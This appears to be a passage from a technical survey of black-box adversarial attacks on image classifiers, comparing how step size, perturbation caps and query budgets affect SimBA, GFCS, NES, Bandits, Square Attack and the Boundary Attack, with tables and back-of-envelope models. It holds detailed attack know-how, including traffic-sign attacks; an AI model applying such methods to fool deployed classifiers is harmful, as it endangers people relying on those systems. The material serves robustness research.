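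Lord and colleagues attacked 2,000 correctly classified ImageNet images on each of three networks, with a budget of 10,000 queries per image. They used either one surrogate (ResNet-152) or the same four as Tashiro and colleagues. The norm cap was √(0.001d), where d is the number of colour values, which is about 12.3 for images of 224 by 224 pixels and 16.4 for the larger images that Inception-v3 takes. Changing every colour value by about 8 levels out of 255 would reach this cap. If a step takes the perturbation over the cap, the attack scales the perturbation back to the cap and continues.

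| Target | Surrogates | Median queries, ε = 0.2 | Median queries, ε = 2 | Ratio | Success rate, ε = 0.2 | Success rate, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 1 | 117 | 15 | 7.8 | 99.45% | 99.65% |
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 91.5 | 11 | 8.3 | 99.65% | 99.90% |
| Inception-v3 | 1 | 275 | 36 | 7.6 | 95.10% | 98.50% |
| ResNet-50 | 4 | 108.5 | 14 | 7.8 | 99.80% | 99.90% |
| Inception-v3 | 4 | 227 | 29 | 7.8 | 96.65% | 100% |

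The larger step cut the median number of queries by a factor of about eight, and the success rate rose slightly each time. The standard errors are about 4 to 5% of the medians, so chance is unlikely to explain why the reduction was less than tenfold.

Rounding explains some of the shortfall. An attack can stop only after a whole step, so an image that needs 12 steps at ε = 0.2 would need 1.2 steps at ε = 2 and so takes two. Rounding probably adds about one query on average. That would account for about half the difference on ResNet-50 with one surrogate, where the median was 11 queries instead of 9.2, but little of it on Inception-v3, where the median was 36 instead of 27.5. Larger steps may also be less reliable, because the surrogate's gradient describes the slope at the start of a step and is a poorer guide to what happens at a distance of 2 than at 0.2.

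The comparison with the linear model is rough because the model assumes orthogonal directions, a constant gain per unit of step length and no norm cap. ODS directions can overlap, they change as the image changes, and the cap may shorten later steps, so a ratio close to ten would have been partly luck.

Lord and colleagues don't explain why the success rate rose. One likely reason is that at ε = 2 the attack can travel about eight times as far within its budget of 10,000 queries. A larger step may also carry the attack past a local minimum where every small step fails.

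### Why the trade-off remains

Small steps look like a poor choice in the table, but the comparison gives no credit for a small final norm. Lord and colleagues don't report the norms of the successful perturbations, and their cap of 12.3 was loose. It was about three times SimBA's average norm of 3.98, and nearly nine times the median norm of 1.40 that Tashiro and colleagues measured for SimBA-ODS at ε = 0.2.

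The norm must have grown for most images, because a single accepted step of length 2 is longer than 1.40 unless clipping to the valid colour range shortens it. We can estimate the increase for ResNet-50 with four surrogates by assuming that successive steps are roughly at right angles and that the number of queries per accepted step stays the same. Then ρ ≈ √T·ε. The steps became ten times as long and their number fell by a factor of 7.75, so the norm grew by a factor of 10/√7.75, or about 3.6, to a median of about 5.0.

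The right-angle assumption seems reasonable. Under it, a norm of 1.40 at ε = 0.2 implies 49 accepted steps. The median of 108.5 queries is then 2.2 per step, which is plausible for an attack that sometimes has to try both signs or a new direction. If all the steps had pointed the same way, seven would have been enough, at an implausible 15 queries each. But the norm and the query count come from different papers that used different images, so the estimate of 5.0 could easily be off by a third.

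Under these assumptions, the larger step gave a slightly worse tradeoff than the linear model predicts. In that model, using a tenth as many queries multiplies the norm by √10, or about 3.2, and leaves Qρ² unchanged. Here, using an eighth as many queries multiplied the norm by about 3.6, so Qρ² rose by about two-thirds. The larger step suits an attacker who has few queries and a generous cap on the norm, but not one who needs the smallest possible change.

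#### Tighter caps

Tashiro and colleagues applied a harder test to SimBA-ODS at ε = 0.2, capping the perturbation norm at 5. They let each attack finish and counted it as a failure if the norm was above the cap. The success rate was still 99.7% for untargeted attacks, but for targeted ones it fell from 98.3% to 90.3%. Lord and colleagues object to judging SimBA this way, since the attack might have stayed within the limit if it had been designed to. They therefore scale the perturbation back during the search.

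The paper that introduced GFCS repeats its untargeted attacks on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with the perturbation norm capped at 5. With one surrogate, SimBA-ODS and GFCS both levelled off at a slightly lower success rate than some competitors, although GFCS still needed the fewest queries on easy images. The paper attributes the lower success rate to the directions that SimBA-ODS draws, which GFCS also uses as a fallback. The step size may also have contributed, because six orthogonal steps of length 2 already produce a norm of 4.9. The results are plotted as success rate against queries, so they don't show how far below the cap the successful perturbations ended.

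In an extreme case, Lord and colleagues tested GFCS on CIFAR-10 with a norm cap of about 1.75, and they say they kept its step at 2 in all their experiments. If so, the first accepted step exceeded the cap and the attack scaled it back, so the perturbation had the maximum norm from the start. GFCS and all its competitors still succeeded on every image well within 10,000 queries. With steps this long, the cap determines the norm and ε has little effect on it.

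### How large the steps can be

Lord and colleagues chose the step of 2 after trying several lengths on a separate set of images. They ran GFCS with one surrogate on each of the three networks and plotted the median queries and the success rate against the step length. The best length differed between networks, so they settled on one that worked reasonably well for all three. More extreme settings lowered the median further but also reduced the number of successes by about 1%. An attacker who looks only at the median would miss this loss, because a few extra failures among the hardest images hardly change the median.

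Kumar, Vishnu and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicle Technology*, found a stronger effect in the same direction. They attacked a small network that recognised 43 types of German traffic sign, using SimBA, a modified SimBA and a white-box attack on a surrogate. All three attacks succeeded less often as the step size increased. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to overshooting, since a long step can jump over the region where the classifier errs.

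SimBA never keeps a step that makes things worse, so overshooting can't undo its progress. But overshooting can leave the attack with no acceptable step, if every direction that would help at a short distance hurts at a longer one. Guo and colleagues' plot shows some such directions. Kumar and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with Lord and colleagues' results if the traffic-sign attacks used steps already too long for their network. ODS directions may also tolerate longer steps than random ones, because they follow the surrogate's gradients. Kumar and colleagues plot only the success rate against ε, not the number of queries or the final norm, so their experiment doesn't show what the attacker gained or lost overall.

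### When a better setting looks like a better method

Step size also affects comparisons between attacks. GFCS first tries the gradient of the surrogate's margin, which is the direction that should most quickly help a wrong class overtake the correct one. If this fails for every surrogate, it tries random ODS directions until one works, then returns to the margin gradients. With one surrogate, it used a median of 6 queries on VGG-16 (99.90% success rate), 4 on ResNet-50 (99.85%) and 18 on Inception-v3 (98.60%).

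On VGG-16, GFCS needed 6 queries, while SimBA-ODS needed 117 at its default step and 15 at the same step as GFCS. The larger step therefore accounts for a factor of 7.8 in the roughly 20-fold saving, and the new choice of directions for a factor of 2.5. On the other two networks, the step accounts for a factor of about 8 and the directions for 2 to 3. Comparing GFCS only with the default version of SimBA-ODS would credit the new algorithm with a saving that came mostly from the larger step.

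The new directions still affect the success rate. Removing the ODS fallback and using only the margin gradients lowered it to 58.55% on VGG-16, 75.90% on ResNet-50 and 38.25% on Inception-v3. Using four surrogates raised these figures to 98.65%, 96.50% and 80.20%. Lord and colleagues also tried SimBA with a fixed set of directions built from the gradients of other images, and it did no better than SimBA-DCT, which uses low-frequency waves. A surrogate seems to help because the attacker can recompute its gradients for the image being attacked.

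GFCS still outperformed SimBA-ODS in targeted attacks on 1,000 images with four surrogates, although it used the fallback at least once on more than half of the images. It also needed the fewest queries against a version of Inception-v3 trained to resist simple one-step attacks.

Lord and colleagues found a similar problem with two other attacks. P-RGF estimates the target's gradient from a batch of random directions, which it tilts towards the surrogate's gradient, and then takes a step. ODS-RGF, by Tashiro and colleagues, uses ODS directions for the batch instead. With default settings and one surrogate, ODS-RGF needed far fewer queries. Most of this advantage disappeared when Lord and colleagues gave P-RGF the settings of ODS-RGF, a step of 0.5 and ten samples per estimate:

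| Target | P-RGF, default settings | P-RGF, settings of ODS-RGF | ODS-RGF |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 128 | 48 | 44 |
| ResNet-50 | 62 | 16 | 33 |
| Inception-v3 | 282 | 90 | 77 |

On ResNet-50, the older attack's median query count was now half that of the newer one. The experiment changed the batch size as well as the step size, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to larger steps.

ODS-RGF may still find smaller perturbations than P-RGF. Lord and colleagues count queries under a loose cap on the norm, so their results would not show this difference. Tashiro and colleagues compared the two methods on ResNet-50, listing a single set of settings, and reported a median norm of 1.50 for ODS-RGF and 2.08 for P-RGF. ODS-RGF also took fewer queries on average, 133 against 211.

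### Other sweeps and adaptive steps

A brief search that included work from 2025 and 2026 found no other sweep of a SimBA-type attack on images that reports both queries and final norms. A simple experiment would run the attack without a norm cap at several values of ε, using the same images, directions and objective each time, and record Q and ρ when the label changes. If Qρ² stayed roughly constant, the linear model would be a good guide.

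The closest recent study, *Opportunistic Target Selection* (Tariolle and Yger, 2026), varies the attack's objective rather than the step size. Tariolle and Yger ran SimBA at a single setting, with an L∞ norm cap of 8/255, and after a few iterations switched from lowering the probability of the correct class to raising that of the leading wrong class. This increased the success rate on ResNet-50 from 43% to 70% within 10,000 iterations, for 100 images. The timing of the switch, anywhere from 5 to 500 iterations, made no significant difference.

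The size of this effect is a reason to hold the objective fixed in any test of step size. Tashiro and colleagues' results for SimBA-DCT suggest a similar effect. Like Guo and colleagues, they used ε = 0.2 on ResNet-50, but they used a margin as the objective and needed an average of 909 queries rather than 1,283. Different images may account for some of this gap.

Outside image classification, *Boundary on the Table* (2025) varies the step size of a decision-based attack on tabular data, such as credit-card applications. With larger steps, the attack needed fewer iterations to fool a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) on every example. The reduction varied between datasets. At a step size of 0.3, the attack needed fewer than three iterations on records of noughts-and-crosses games but more than seven on credit-card applications.

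Andriushchenko and colleagues had already argued that small L2 steps might waste queries. Guo and colleagues proposed an adaptive step size, but the same search found no test of it in a SimBA-type attack.

In the linear model, an adaptive step helps only if the attacker fits it to each image. With a norm cap of 4 and a budget of 1,000 queries, an attack on an image that needs a total change Tε of 100 fails at ε = 0.2 because the norm reaches 4.47. At ε = 0.155, it succeeds in about 970 queries with a norm of 3.94. For an image that needs a total change of only 40, the attacker could use steps of 0.35 and finish in about 170 queries, instead of 300 at ε = 0.2, with a norm of 3.74. The attacker could estimate the total change needed from how much the first few steps lower the margin.

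Varying ε within a single attack would be counterproductive in this model, because equal steps give the smallest norm for a given number of steps and total change. For a total of 40, a hundred steps of 0.1 followed by 75 steps of 0.4 produce a norm of 3.61, while 175 equal steps produce 3.02. On a real classifier, the gain per step changes during the attack, so adjusting ε might still help. *Guessing Smart* (2018) does this for the Boundary Attack, shortening the steps after repeated failures and restoring their full length after a success. After about 10,000 queries, however, the attack wastes queries by returning to long steps too often.

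## Experiments that cap the perturbation and count queries

In SimBA, the attacker trades off queries against perturbation size by choosing the step size. In experiments that cap the perturbation's norm, the trade-off depends on the cap the experimenter chooses. With a tighter cap, the same attack needs more queries or fails on more images.

Most of these experiments cap the L∞ norm, usually at 0.05 on ImageNet and at 8/255 (about 0.031) on CIFAR-10. Good attacks under an L∞ cap change nearly every colour value by the full amount. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, changing every value by 0.05 gives an L2 norm of 19.4, about five times SimBA's average. Query counts at an L∞ cap of 0.05 are therefore a poor guide to how many queries an attack would need to keep the L2 norm small.

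### Estimating slopes from random probes

The score-based attack of Ilyas and colleagues goes by the name NES, after natural evolution strategies, the optimisation method it borrows. It estimates how steeply the classifier's loss rises or falls with each colour value. The attacker adds random noise to the current image b times, queries the classifier each time, and combines the answers:

g ≈ (1/(bσ)) · Σ (ℓᵢ − ℓ̄)·pᵢ.

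Here pᵢ is the i-th noise pattern, ℓᵢ is the loss it produced and ℓ̄ is the average loss of the batch. Noise that raised the loss counts in favour of its own direction, and noise that lowered it counts against. The attacker then moves the image against g to lower the loss. Three settings control the process:

- The probe size σ is the strength of the noise. It affects only the probes, not the perturbation that the attack keeps. If σ is too large, curvature distorts the estimate, and if it is too small, rounding in the reported scores hides the differences.
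- The number of samples b is the number of queries behind each estimate.
- The step size ε is the distance that each colour value moves after each estimate.

The estimates are very rough. Suppose the classifier is linear, all its slopes are equally steep, and the image has 268,203 colour values. With 50 samples, the estimate has the right sign for only about 50.5% of the values. But the attack moves all of them, so about 2,900 more values move the right way than the wrong way, which lowers the margin.

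This surplus grows with the square root of the number of queries. Halving the L∞ cap halves what each value contributes, so the attacker needs twice the surplus and therefore four times as many queries. SimBA in the pixel basis needs only twice as many queries for half the L∞ norm, because it changes one value at a time and leaves most values unchanged.

The fourfold rule assumes that the perturbation combines all the estimates made so far, and whether it does depends on ε. With a step of twice the cap, each update would overwrite everything before it, and with a tiny step, the perturbation would never reach the cap. Between these extremes, splitting 1,000 queries into 20 estimates of 50 samples or 10 of 100 makes little difference in the linear model.

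Ilyas, Engstrom and Madry later designed an attack, Bandits, that uses two more pieces of information, which they call priors. Slopes change little from one step to the next, so the attack keeps a running estimate and corrects it at each step. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar slopes, so the attack estimates one slope for each square tile. Tiles of 6 by 6 pixels reduce the number of unknown slopes from 268,203 to about 7,500. If the slopes within a tile were identical, the same accuracy would take a thirty-sixth of the queries.

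The measured savings are much smaller. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (Wang, 2022) tested both attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with an L∞ cap of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. The table gives the average number of queries, with the success rate in brackets.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,763 (86.8%) | 1,335 (91.3%) | 918 (93.5%) |
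| Bandits | 1,339 (91.6%) | 854 (96.6%) | 596 (95.4%) |
| Square Attack | 217 (99.5%) | 78 (100%) | 31 (100%) |

Bandits needed 24 to 36% fewer queries than NES and also succeeded more often. Query counts can vary a good deal between papers, even at the same perturbation cap. *Improving Query Efficiency of Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) reported an average of 3,985 queries for NES on Inception-v3, more than twice Wang's figure. It allowed 60,000 queries per image, and the attack succeeded on all 100 images. Part of the difference comes from the hard images that Wang's runs failed on. If Wang's average leaves out failures, as is usual, counting each failure as 10,000 queries raises it to about 2,850.

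Software errors can also affect the counts. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the published Bandits code chose its test images without first scaling the pixel values as the networks expect. After they fixed this, the average on Inception-v3 was 957 queries rather than the original paper's 1,117, and the failure rate on VGG-16 was 2.0% rather than 8.4%.

#### Samples per estimate

Bai and colleagues tested the effect of b with their own attack, NP-Attack, which uses a network that can reconstruct an image from a compact description. The attacker applies the NES update to the description instead of the pixels, reconstructs the image and clips it to stay within the perturbation cap. The reconstructed image keeps the structure of the original, so the attack uses fewer queries on patterns that look like noise.

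The test used 200 handwritten digits from MNIST, an L∞ cap of 0.2 and a budget of 7,000 queries. The last column, which uses the averages, is the product that stays constant in the linear model:

| Samples b | Success rate | Average queries Q | Average L2 norm ρ | Qρ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.0% | 723 | 4.37 | 13,800 |
| 20 | 98.5% | 786 | 3.95 | 12,300 |
| 30 | 99.0% | 940 | 3.67 | 12,600 |
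| 40 | 99.0% | 1,074 | 3.47 | 12,900 |
| 50 | 99.0% | 1,203 | 3.33 | 13,300 |

Increasing the samples from 10 to 50 raised the query count by two-thirds and lowered the L2 norm by about a quarter, while the product varied by only 13%. The linear model predicts a constant product for slope estimates too. A perturbation of norm ρ along an estimate from Q queries lowers the margin by about ρ·‖g‖·√(Q/d), where ‖g‖ is the length of the true gradient. Setting this equal to the starting margin m gives Qρ² = d(m/‖g‖)², which does not depend on b or ε.

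The close agreement may be partly luck, because the redrawn image already differs from the original before the attack begins, clipping at 0.2 limits the norm, and the figures are averages over images of varying difficulty. Still, the experiment shows that an attacker can use more queries to get a smaller L2 norm even when the L∞ cap is fixed, as it was across all five versions.

### Square Attack

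Square Attack, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, does not estimate gradients. After the opening stripes, the attacker changes one square patch per trial, at a random position. Each of the patch's three colour channels is randomly raised or lowered by the full cap. The attacker keeps the new image if the margin falls. A larger patch therefore makes a larger step without increasing the perturbation's norm.

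The number of queries depends little on the initial patch area. On ResNet-50, with a perturbation cap of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries, Andriushchenko and colleagues varied this area from 1.25% to 40% of the image. The attack fooled every image at every setting, with an average below 140 queries and a median below 20. At their chosen setting of 5%, the average was 73 and the median 11. By contrast, a tenfold change in the step size of SimBA-ODS changed its median query count about eightfold.

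The shape of the change matters more. When the attack changed the same number of pixels but scattered them over the image, the average rose from 73 to 339 queries. With square patches but a random sign for every value, the average was 153. Convolutional networks, including all three in Wang's test, scan the image with small square filters. For a given area, a square fully contains more filter positions than any other shape, so it can change the filters' responses the most.

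The attack also has an L2 version. To strengthen the perturbation in one window without exceeding the cap, the attacker erases it in another and transfers that window's share of the norm. With an L2 cap of 5 and a budget of 10,000 queries, the attack averaged 616 queries on ResNet-50 (99.3% success) and 1,100 on Inception-v3 (92.9%). Under the same limits, SimBA-DCT succeeded on only 87.3% and 64.5% of images. Its steps are orthogonal, so it can't undo an early step that turned out to be of little use, and it makes no more progress once the norm reaches 5.

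#### Why the patches shrink

The linear model gives a reason for shrinking the patches. Suppose again that all slopes are equally steep, with random signs. Let f be the share of colour values that the perturbation currently moves the right way, minus the share it moves the wrong way. Each trial picks new random signs for the perturbation at k colour values.

At the start f is near zero, so a repaint is as likely to help as to harm. The typical size of its effect grows with √k, which favours large patches. Later, a repaint also destroys about k·f of the surplus already gained, and a large patch almost never improves the image. The best compromise is k ≈ 0.75/f². At this size, each query raises f by an amount proportional to 1/f, so f² grows in proportion to Q and comes to about 0.4Q/d. Two results follow:

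- The best share of the image to repaint is about 1.85/Q, so it shrinks in proportion to the queries already spent.
- Halving the cap doubles the f that the attack needs and so quadruples the queries, as it does for NES.

Andriushchenko and colleagues set their schedule by hand, but it is close to this formula over much of its range. At query 100 their patches cover 1.25% of the image, compared with 1.85% in the model. At query 500 the figures are 0.63% and 0.37%, and at query 9,000 both are about 0.02%. The schedule starts with much smaller patches than the model does, perhaps because the stripes have already moved the image some way towards misclassification. The model also doesn't account for real slopes being similar across neighbouring pixels.

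In this model, the best patch size depends only on the number of queries already made. Andriushchenko and colleagues, however, rescale their schedule to the budget, so patches shrink sooner when fewer queries are available. Their convergence proof for a variant of the attack also ties the step length to the total number of iterations. But the proof leaves out the perturbation cap and, like the theorem for SimBA, guarantees only that the slopes become small.

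### Tests of the schedule

Wang tried two other lists of halving points on the same three networks, again with a cap of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. One list shrinks the patches earlier, with five halvings in the first 200 queries where Andriushchenko and colleagues have three. It raised the average number of queries from 218 to 272 on Inception-v3, from 78 to 92 on ResNet-50 and from 31.9 to 33.5 on VGG-16. With the other list, the averages were 236, 74 and 30.5, in the same order. Success rates were at least 99.6% in all these runs.

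Wang concludes that the original schedule isn't optimal but that moving the halving points achieves little. The evidence for an improvement is weak. The second list used about 5% fewer queries on two networks and 8% more on the third. When Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated their attack on ResNet-50 with ten random seeds, the average varied by about two queries, so a saving of four could be chance. Wang's baseline also contains a halving at query 500 that the original schedule lacks.

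Changing several squares at once made the attack worse. With 16 squares per trial, the average roughly doubled, to 431 queries on Inception-v3, 194 on ResNet-50 and 78 on VGG-16. The attacker must keep or reject all the squares together, so harmful ones often cancel out helpful ones. As with a patch that is too large, this increases the number of queries but not the norm of the perturbation.

#### A schedule that adapts to the attack

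In *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021) replaced the fixed schedule with a small neural network. Its inputs are the number of queries used so far and a running measure of how often recent trials succeeded, and its output is the side length of the next square. They trained the network with 1,000-query attacks on a single CIFAR-10 classifier to which they had full access, then used it in black-box attacks on other classifiers. The squares it chooses shrink over time, but more slowly while trials keep succeeding.

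They compared it with two fixed schedules: the original, rescaled to each budget, and the one in AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks for testing classifiers. AutoAttack's version starts with patches covering 80% of the image and halves them at the same query counts whatever the budget. The table shows robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. The attacks differed only in their size schedule, and all targeted a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to resist attacks, with an L∞ cap of 8/255.

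| Query budget | Rescaled schedule | AutoAttack schedule | Learned schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 80.6% | 80.0% | 76.9% |
| 1,000 | 76.7% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
| 2,500 | 70.8% | 72.2% | 69.8% |
| 5,000 | 67.5% | 69.2% | 67.6% |

The learned schedule fooled the classifier on an extra 3.7% of images at 500 queries, but had no advantage over the rescaled schedule at 5,000. Rescaling probably explains much of this pattern. At query 400 of a 500-query attack, the rescaled patches cover about 0.12% of the image. At query 400 of a 5,000-query attack, they still cover 3.75%, 32 times as much. Wang's early-shrinking list also did badly, so shrinking too soon seems to weaken an attack considerably. AutoAttack's patches suit a short attack slightly better but stay too large in a long one.

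Whether a query budget is short depends on the difficulty of the attack. Yatsura and colleagues ran targeted attacks on an undefended ResNet-50 with a cap of 0.05. At 5,000 queries, their version, which also learned which colours to try, succeeded on 84% of the correctly classified images, against 56% for the original. At 500 queries, the rates were 13% and 0.5%. In untargeted attacks on the same network, both versions reached 100% by 5,000 queries. The original targeted attack started with patches of only 1% of the image, which may have been too small for such short budgets.

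These results make the usual plots of success rate against queries harder to interpret. A curve from one long run shows how many images the attack had fooled by query 500, but the attack was following a schedule meant for 10,000 queries. A separate run designed for 500 queries could fool more images or fewer.

### What a tighter cap costs

Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack at two L∞ caps on the same three ImageNet networks. The perturbations are visible at 0.05, but the researchers describe them as imperceptible at 4/255, a cap about 3.2 times smaller. The averages and medians below cover only successful attacks.

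| Network | Average queries at 0.05 | Average queries at 4/255 | Ratio | Median at 0.05 | Median at 4/255 | Success rate at 0.05 | Success rate at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 31 | 424 | 13.7 | 1 | 115 | 100% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 73 | 652 | 8.9 | 11 | 213 | 100% | 99.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 197 | 1,013 | 5.1 | 24 | 391 | 99.7% | 94.6% |

The ratios would be 3.2 if the number of queries grew in inverse proportion to the cap, and 3.2², or about 10, under the fourfold rule. The measured averages lie on both sides of 10, so the linear model's version for attacks that change the whole image predicts roughly how the number of queries grows as the cap shrinks.

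The ratio for Inception-v3 is too low because the attack failed on 5.4% of images at the tighter cap and the average excludes them. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries, the budget at the wider cap, raises the ratio to 6.6. The medians rose much more than the averages, by factors of 16 to 115. At 0.05, the opening stripes alone fool VGG-16 on at least half of the images, so the median is one query, the minimum. At 4/255, the stripes are weaker, and the attack has to search beyond them on a typical image.

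Starting from stripes lowers the average query count proportionally less than the median. On ResNet-50 with perturbations capped at 0.05, starting from random noise raised the median from 11 to 26 queries and the average from 73 to 91. Hard images dominate the average, and a good start saves only a small share of the queries they need.

Two caps are too few to tell whether the exchange rate is constant. It probably gets worse as the cap approaches the smallest perturbation that can fool the classifier, because no number of queries is enough below that point. In the model, f can't exceed 1, and it rises slowly once most values move the right way.

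The MNIST results of Bai and colleagues also suggest that the number of queries needed rises steeply as the cap shrinks. They varied the L∞ cap from 0.10 to 0.30, with ten samples per estimate. At a cap of 0.3, 98% of attacks succeeded within 1,000 queries. At 0.2, the success rate reached 98% with a budget of 7,000, though it may have done so with a smaller one. The fourfold rule predicts that a cap two-thirds as large needs 2.25 times the budget for the same success rate, so the actual increase could be up to about three times the predicted one.

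The choice of cap can also change how attacks compare. On an MNIST classifier trained to resist L∞ attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues gave several attacks 10,000 queries at three L2 caps and measured robust accuracy:

| L2 cap | SimBA | Bandits | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 87.6% | 80.1% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 75.8% | 32.4% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 58.1% | 12.5% | 0.6% |

At a perturbation cap of 2.0, Bandits looks only slightly stronger than SimBA, but at 2.5 the classifier withstands SimBA on more than twice as many images as Bandits. Reporting results at a single cap could therefore make the gap look small or large, depending on the cap chosen.

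### Query counts in 2026

Square Attack is still hard to beat at the usual caps. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* introduces an attack called RIBA, which tries to learn more from each answer. The attacker keeps a probability distribution over perturbations and trains a tiny network to predict how well a perturbation will work. After each query, the attacker updates the distribution 120 times and the network 40 times, using the stored answers. The experiments allowed 10,000 queries per image:

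| Target and L∞ cap | Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SimBA | 99.8% | 233 | 116 |
| | Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| | RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet, 0.05 | SimBA | 84.8% | 1,567 | 1,021 |
| | Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| | RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet, 0.05 | SimBA | 80.4% | 1,154 | 690 |
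| | Square Attack | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
| | RIBA | 100% | 311 | 79 |

ViT-B/16 is a transformer, a type of network that doesn't scan the image with small filters. RIBA was clearly better than Square Attack only on CIFAR-10, where its developers had tuned its settings. On ImageNet, RIBA needed more queries on average on both networks, but it needed fewer for the hardest 5% of images on Inception-v3, averaging 2,069 against 2,779. Square Attack's overall average on Inception-v3 is consistent across three papers, at 197, 217 and 221 queries.

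RIBA can also send several perturbations at once. On 200 CIFAR-10 images, batches of eight cut the number of rounds from 107 to 24, which shortens the attacker's wait but raises the number of queries from 107 to about 192. Larger samples in NP-Attack similarly reduced the number of steps but raised the number of queries.

At tighter caps, the choice of objective matters more. Tariolle and Yger ran 4,500 attacks on five ImageNet classifiers at an L∞ cap of 8/255, using 100 images. They ran each attack with and without Opportunistic Target Selection, their method of switching early to targeting the leading wrong class. Budgets were 10,000 iterations for SimBA and Square Attack and 5,000 for Bandits. A SimBA iteration takes about 1.4 to 1.5 queries. Each cell gives the success rate without the method, then with it.

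| Classifier | SimBA | Square Attack | Bandits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 77% → 78% | 100% → 100% | 47% → 46% |
| ResNet-18 | 85% → 90% | 100% → 100% | 37% → 35% |
| VGG-16 | 84% → 85% | 100% → 100% | 49% → 41% |
| ResNet-50 | 43% → 70% | 81% → 94% | 25% → 24% |
| ViT-B/16 | 46% → 52% | 100% → 100% | 28% → 24% |

For this test, Tariolle and Yger removed Square Attack's margin objective and had it lower only the probability of the correct class, which can fall without causing an error. With a budget of 15,000 queries, Square Attack succeeded on 85.0% of images on ResNet-50 without the margin objective and 98.7% with it. Once the margin objective was restored, committing to a class brought no further gain. Committing to a random wrong class cut the success rate on ResNet-50 to 14% for SimBA and 53% for Square Attack.

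These figures don't fit on the same curve as the older ones. Square Attack with the margin objective averaged 1,453 queries on ResNet-50 at 8/255, whereas Andriushchenko and colleagues had measured 652 at the tighter cap of 4/255. Tariolle and Yger used fewer images and a longer schedule. ResNet-50 was also the hardest of their five networks to attack, so they may have used a newer, more resistant version. Bandits did far worse than in Wang's test, but it had half the budget and a tighter cap, and its settings may not have suited the task. Reliably measuring how the cap affects query counts requires runs that change only the cap.

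A low query count can also come from a larger perturbation cap. *GRAPE* presents an attack that averaged 341 queries on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, compared with 1,123 to 3,222 for rival methods, mostly other forms of Bayesian optimisation. But its L∞ cap was 0.2, more than six times the usual 8/255. Square Attack needed 147 queries at the usual cap on another ResNet-18.

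## Experiments that fix the queries and measure the perturbation

Small changes to the original image rarely alter its label, so most label-only attacks start from a misclassified image and move along the border between right and wrong labels to shrink the perturbation.

The starting image is usually far from the original. For a plain grey picture of 224 by 224 pixels, an image of uniform random noise is at an L2 distance of about 112, roughly 28 times the average norm of SimBA's perturbations. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) starts closer by mixing increasing amounts of noise into the original until the label changes. For a targeted attack, *Guessing Smart* starts from the nearest picture of the target class in the ImageNet validation set and finds the decision boundary by binary search, usually in fewer than ten queries.

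From then on, each query either lowers the smallest norm found so far or leaves it unchanged, so plotting norm against queries gives a falling curve. A reader can use the curve to find the norm reached within a given query budget or the number of queries needed to get under a given norm cap.

### Sideways and inward steps

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues repeats two moves:

1. **Sideways.** The attacker draws random noise, scales it to a fraction of the current norm, adds it, and projects the result onto the sphere around the original, so the distance to the original stays the same. One query checks the label.
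2. **Inward.** If the label is still wrong, the attacker moves a small fraction of the remaining distance towards the original and checks again.

The attack adjusts both fractions as it runs. If the border is nearly flat over the length of a sideways step, about half of these steps should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the step is too long and the attack shortens it, and if about half or more do, the attack lengthens it. The attack also reduces the inward fraction when too few inward steps succeed and increases it when too many do. It has converged when the inward fraction approaches zero.

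With enough queries, this simple search finds very small perturbations. On ResNet-50, its median squared error per colour value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, between the results of two white-box attacks, DeepFool (7.5 × 10⁻⁸) and Carlini & Wagner (2.2 × 10⁻⁷). The search's median is equivalent to an L2 norm of about 0.12 if colour values run from 0 to 1. The search averaged about 1.2 million queries per image over 20 images.

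A rough estimate, worked out here rather than taken from a paper, shows why progress slows. Suppose the border is flat, and let r be the current norm divided by the smallest norm that would change the label. A random sideways step of s times the current norm takes the image either deeper into the region of wrong labels or back out of it. For a step that only one in six random steps would beat, the attacker can then move inward by up to

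s·r/√d − s²/2

times the current norm, where d is the number of colour values. The best s is r/√d, which allows an inward step of r²/(2d). When the norm halves, this fraction falls to a quarter, so each halving takes four times as many queries as the one before. The fourfold rule therefore applies to label-only attacks too, as long as the border is flat and the norm is well above its minimum.

#### Settings for a short attack

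Brendel and colleagues' code starts with both fractions at 0.01. *Guessing Smart* raises the sideways fraction to 0.05 and lowers the inward one to 0.002. The estimate above suggests why this helps. On an image with 268,203 colour values, the original steps work only while the norm is more than about 520 times its minimum, whereas the changed steps work down to about 34 times.

Targeted attacks on ImageNet probably start between these two thresholds. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the targeted Boundary Attack still had a median norm of 87 after 1,000 queries, about 90 times the average they give for a white-box attack. With the original settings, an attack would have to use its first queries to shorten its steps.

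*Guessing Smart* also replaces the rule for adjusting the steps. With fewer than 15,000 queries, the success statistics were so noisy that the original rule did more harm than good. That rule seemed designed to reach near-zero norms eventually, while the new one is designed for early progress. Besides the reset after each success, the new rule restores the full step length after 50 failures in a row.

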